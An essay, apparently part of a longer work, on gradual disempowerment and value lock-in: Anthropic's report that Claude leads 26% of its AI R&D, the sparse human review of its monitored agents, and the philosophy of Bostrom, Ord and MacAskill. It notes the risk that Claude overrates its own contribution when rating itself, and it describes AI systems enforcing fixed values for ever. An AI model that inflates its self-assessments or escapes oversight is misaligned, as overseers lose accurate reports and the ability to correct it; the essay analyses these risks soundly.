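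凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

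Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the true figure could be well below 26 per cent. But if the company rated both months in the same way, that bias could not easily explain the whole increase since February.

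The figure shows that a company can willingly hand over a large part of its skilled work within six months, but not how much influence anyone has lost. An architect who never lays a brick still decides what the building looks like. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still far behind them in choosing goals. As long as people choose the goals and can take the work back, they are delegating, which falls well short of disempowerment by the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

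How closely people can supervise the work is less clear. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. Human reviewers received about 50 of these a week, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. Staff also supervise the agents they use, so the agents get more human attention than this, but machines do most of the checking.

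Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests another effect that the index does not measure. A company that depends on its researchers has to take some account of their objections to a project, because they could refuse to work on it or leave. As Claude leads more of the work, their refusal or departure would disrupt the company less. To find out whether this has happened, someone would have to record how often staff objections changed a decision and whether the company could still do without Claude.

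The same post contains a small example of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Anthropic expected its figures to change if they did. Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is for the public to benefit from such checks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

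## Could values be fixed for ever, and would that be a loss too?

People who expect to lose their influence gradually may want to make their values permanent while they still can. If the Romans had managed this in the year 100, their descendants would still love their children, tell jokes, write poetry and play board games. They would also still own slaves and watch people kill one another for entertainment. Nearly everything on Bostrom's list of worthwhile activities would have survived, but so would these great wrongs, and nobody could put them right.

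### Shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, treated both the loss of values and the triumph of narrow ones as disasters. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and sorted such risks into four groups:

- bangs, in which intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster
- crunches, in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman
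- shrieks, in which some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation arises and the things we value then gradually disappear, or nearly do

The main whimper is the erosion of values by competition, which Bostrom described at length two years later. Fixed values can lead to a crunch or a shriek. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world, use advanced surveillance to prevent revolts, and permanently block the way to posthumanity. Or an upload might enhance itself so fast that it could stop everyone else from uploading, and the posthuman world would then reflect one selfish person's preferences. The few people who controlled the first superintelligence could do something similar by choosing its goals.

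Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. By his definition, a regime that permanently fixed the right values would be no disaster, but any regime that fixes its values will believe they are the right ones.

In 2004 Bostrom wanted a singleton to protect eudaemonic agents from competition, but he rejected a "fossilized world" that banned experiments. He thought a singleton could be quite minimal and allow novelty, because it could still step in later if some development threatened its constitution. People could then experiment with almost anything except the constitution, so a mistake in it would be the hardest to correct.

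Such a mistake might also last longer than any in the past. Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that when one country stopped its own development, others went on growing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton has no neighbours to do this. In *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011), he proposed a different ideal of sustainability, in which people look for a course they can sustain instead of a state in which they can stop. He compared humanity to a rocket in flight, which can't burn fuel for ever but would crash if its engine were switched off to save fuel.

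### Dystopias that people want

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One form he described is an unrecoverable dystopia. A small group might force it on everyone else, people might be unable to coordinate to escape it even though nobody wants it, or most people might mistakenly want it.

Ord's examples of the last kind include a world that never recognises some serious injustice and one where people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing. In the second, nobody would be left to reverse the well-meant decision.

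The philosopher William MacAskill used the term "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. The forum post *What is lock-in* notes that he drew on the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of ancient Chinese history when Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for the support of rulers. The Confucians won that support under the Han dynasty, and their ideas shaped Chinese government for about two thousand years.

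Confucianism lasted for centuries, but it changed a great deal in that time, had to live alongside Buddhism, and lost its official position in the twentieth century. Its supporters could preserve their books but had to persuade each new generation to believe what the books said. MacAskill thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can, might make that persuasion unnecessary.

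### Officials who never retire

At first this claim had little technical support. The blogger Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, as part of his case that this century might be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was backed only by informal notes from the physicist Jess Riedel. In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) concluded that an AGI with stable goals could feasibly fix its values permanently. A year later Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman published a much fuller treatment, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*.

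Regimes usually change because their founders die, their heirs disagree with them, their officials become disloyal, and later generations lose or misread what the founders wrote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AGI could remove each of these causes. The founders could store a detailed digital account of their values in many copies, which machines would compare and repair. AI systems that do not age could enforce those values. If one system's values began to change, the others could restore it from an earlier version, so the same officials might still be in place a million years later.

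The storage is the easy part. Let p be the probability that one copy of a stored bit is wrong at a yearly check. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 0.001, this comes to about three in a million. The risk recurs every year, so three copies would probably fail at some point in a million years, but adding copies takes few resources.

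| Copies | Wrong majority in one year | At least one wrong majority in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A hacker or a faulty update might alter all of them at once. If the chance of this were one in 10,000 each year, it would probably happen within 10,000 years, however many copies there were.

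### What error correction cannot fix

Preserving a text perfectly does not fix its meaning. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but the courts have changed their minds about which punishments the phrase covers. A machine told to protect "people" would have to decide whether the word includes an upload that has merged half its mind with a stranger's.

The regime could store the founders' minds too, and wake them to rule on hard cases. But if the founders remembered their rulings, they would gradually change. If the machines reset them after each case, the founders might contradict their earlier rulings, and their answers would depend heavily on how the machines described the case.

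A second gap is that a regime might lack the power to protect itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest claim is that an institution could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. A regime with strong rivals could lose a war, and distant colonies might become rivals.

Bostrom suggested that a singleton should put off settling space until it could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws. The colonists would also have to check their own offspring by ever stricter standards. If the chance of a rebellion were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each later one, the total would never reach 2 per cent. A singleton could therefore last indefinitely even if the risk never fell to zero, though nobody knows how to build a desire to obey into anything.

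The mechanism also does not correct a bad initial choice of values. If the Romans had used it, it would have preserved their view of slavery as reliably as their love of their children.

### Agreement by feedback

Opinions might also become fixed without a regime. Language models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and later models learn from what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a whole population confident in false beliefs that new evidence would hardly change.

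In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round. The AI combines the users' estimates, giving their stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and the users combine the AI's answer with their own measurements, giving its confidence a weight of λ₂. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The group settles on a wrong answer if

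(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Above it, the double-counted confidence grows exponentially while genuine measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few rounds outweigh everything anyone measures later. When the researchers ran the model with the left-hand side at 0.9, the groups approached the truth, but at 1.1 every group became certain of a falsehood.

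This makes lock-in look almost unavoidable for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a crowd grows. They also mention that fact-checking, and models that learn from sources other than people, work against lock-in.

They then replaced the numbers with language. A hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy, acting as an expert, read all the opinions and reported a combined view. On every topic, the opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. But real people might not have agreed so closely, because the same model played everybody and language models are known to give very similar answers.

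The researchers looked for evidence from real users in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after a model is updated with newer human data.

The evidence for the first prediction was mixed, since variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence for the second was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates that the researchers could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary because something else may have changed at the same times as the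 updates.

The study also measured what people talked about, not what they believed, so it is weak evidence that values are converging. A hundred users who all ask about abortion show little variety in their concepts, but they may hold a hundred different views. Still, if a loop like this did narrow opinion shortly before somebody built a lasting institution, the institution could make permanent a set of views that would otherwise have passed.

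### How small is the island?

How much we would lose by fixing values too early depends on how many futures are nearly as good as the best one. If most free and prosperous futures are, then almost any decent set of values would do. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that very few futures come that close. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) concludes that making the future go well, if we survive, is comparable in importance to surviving. MacAskill thinks that making the future go well has more at stake and gets less attention than survival, but is probably harder to influence.

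The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) uses "eutopia" to mean a future close to the best possible one, and compares reaching it to an expedition to an uninhabited island. The trip is easier if the island is large and close, or if the ship navigates well. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the island is small, because even a rich and happy society could have one enormous moral flaw. For example, it might mistreat digital minds and not see that this is wrong, just as most Romans did not see that slavery was wrong.

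They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The average future then has about 3 per cent of the greatest possible value, and only about one in 1,300 has more than half. The argument depends on multiplying the factors, as Yudkowsky's does in *Value is Fragile*. If value were their average instead, half of all futures would pass that mark. The argument is also weaker if the factors are correlated, which they may be, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about others.

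How many possible futures come close to the best one also depends on the moral theory. If more good lives always make the future better, a delightful civilisation that fills one galaxy achieves almost none of the possible value when it could have filled billions. Far more futures come close to the best if value has a ceiling that a modest civilisation can reach.

The Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the series in April 2026. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant who appears to be Moorhouse conceded that scoring futures as fractions of the best one has a "missing mood". Our own world might get a tiny score even with all its pain and harm removed, although a future with such a score sounds barren. Fixing that world for ever would be an enormous loss compared with what could have happened, but nobody living in it need feel deprived. Someone who mainly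 wants love, play and curiosity to survive could reasonably accept that loss, but someone who shares MacAskill's ambitions for the future could not.

### Drifting or freezing

A simple model shows when it would pay to fix values now. Suppose that in each generation, an open society with bad values corrects them with probability c, and one with good values loses them with probability l. In the long run, it spends a share

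c / (c + l)

of its time with good values. Fixing today's values for ever does better only if the chance that they are good is higher than this share. If c is 2 per cent and l is 1 per cent, the share is two-thirds, so people should fix their values only if they are more than two-thirds sure of them. If l is 4 per cent, the share falls to a third, and fixing them looks much more attractive.

Much of the disagreement is about these two numbers. People who expect uploads to compete as Bostrom described will think l is high, while people who see the abolition of slavery as an improvement in values will think c is high. But the people who now judge abolition an improvement grew up after it, so it may have shaped the values they judge it by.

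Slowing all change does not help in the long run. A rule that makes every change half as likely halves both c and l and leaves the share unchanged. To improve the share, a safeguard has to block losses and let corrections through, and people would need to agree on which changes are losses and which are corrections.

The model assumes that a society can always change again. But suppose each generation has a one in 1,000 chance of getting permanently stuck with bad values. After 1,000 generations, about 25,000 years, the society would have only a 37 per cent chance of having escaped this. So even people who want an open future need safeguards against irreversible mistakes. They would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to stop anyone from locking in everything else, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox.

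One way to reduce the conflict is to protect capacities and leave opinions free. People came to see that slavery was wrong partly because they could feel sympathy and reason about what they felt. A society that kept those abilities could still correct many of its mistakes. But it would need the ban Hughes wanted on editing those abilities away, and that ban might also rule out the new emotions that Bostrom hoped posthumans would discover.

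### Time to think

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity put off the irreversible choices. It should first make itself reasonably safe from existential risks, then spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what kind of future to aim for. MacAskill has defended the same idea. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would forecast the result of such a process, whereas in a long reflection people would do the thinking themselves and could notice when it was going wrong.

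A long reflection would put very little of the universe beyond our reach. Ord estimated that we lose access to about one part in five billion of it each year as it expands, so a thousand years of reflection would lose us one part in five million. But if the reflection also held up research on ageing, a woman of seventy could die before a treatment arrived. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a good posthuman future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years from then would come too late. A long reflection need not delay medicine, since it has to postpone only what people cannot undo. But a cure for ageing might keep the same rulers in power for centuries, so it isn't obvious whether the cure would have to be postponed too.

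Enforcement is a harder problem. A single group that launched self-copying probes towards other galaxies could end the reflection for everybody, so somebody would need the power to stop that group. Hanson argued against the idea in a 2021 blog post, partly because a world government strong enough to enforce such a pause might be slow to end it. This is a serious objection, since that government would have no outside rival to put pressure on it. The founders could write an expiry date into its constitution, but that would help only if someone else were strong enough to enforce it.

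People might also still disagree at the end. *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in MacAskill's series, discusses whether most people would aim at the good, and what they could achieve by bargaining if they did not. In the island comparison, MacAskill and finm note that the expedition can succeed without everyone on board reaching the shore. Groups with different ideals might agree to divide up the galaxies, for instance. Such a bargain suits people who only want room for their own way of life, but it would not satisfy an abolitionist whose neighbours wanted a galaxy with slaves.

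If people did agree, it might be for a bad reason. They would presumably consult AI systems as they reflected, and if everybody used the same few, the feedback that Qiu and colleagues describe could produce agreement without insight. Separate groups could instead reflect with separately trained models and compare their conclusions only occasionally, so that if they went wrong, they would probably go wrong in different ways.

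MacAskill calls the intermediate goal "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future without first having settled what that future is. He returned to the idea in *Viatopia*, a January 2026 essay published by Forethought. The practical proposals are still tentative, and in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) he describes his suggestions as only potential actions that nobody has examined in depth.

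Individuals could use a smaller version of the same idea. In a footnote to his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" for people who edit their own minds. Before the change, an upload would authorise an overseer, either a trusted friend or an unedited copy of herself, to reverse it within a fixed period if the overseer judged that she would not have approved of the result beforehand. This could help someone who had accidentally edited away her sense of humour, and the time limit would stop her old self from controlling her for ever. But the overseer might also reverse a change that only her later self could appreciate.
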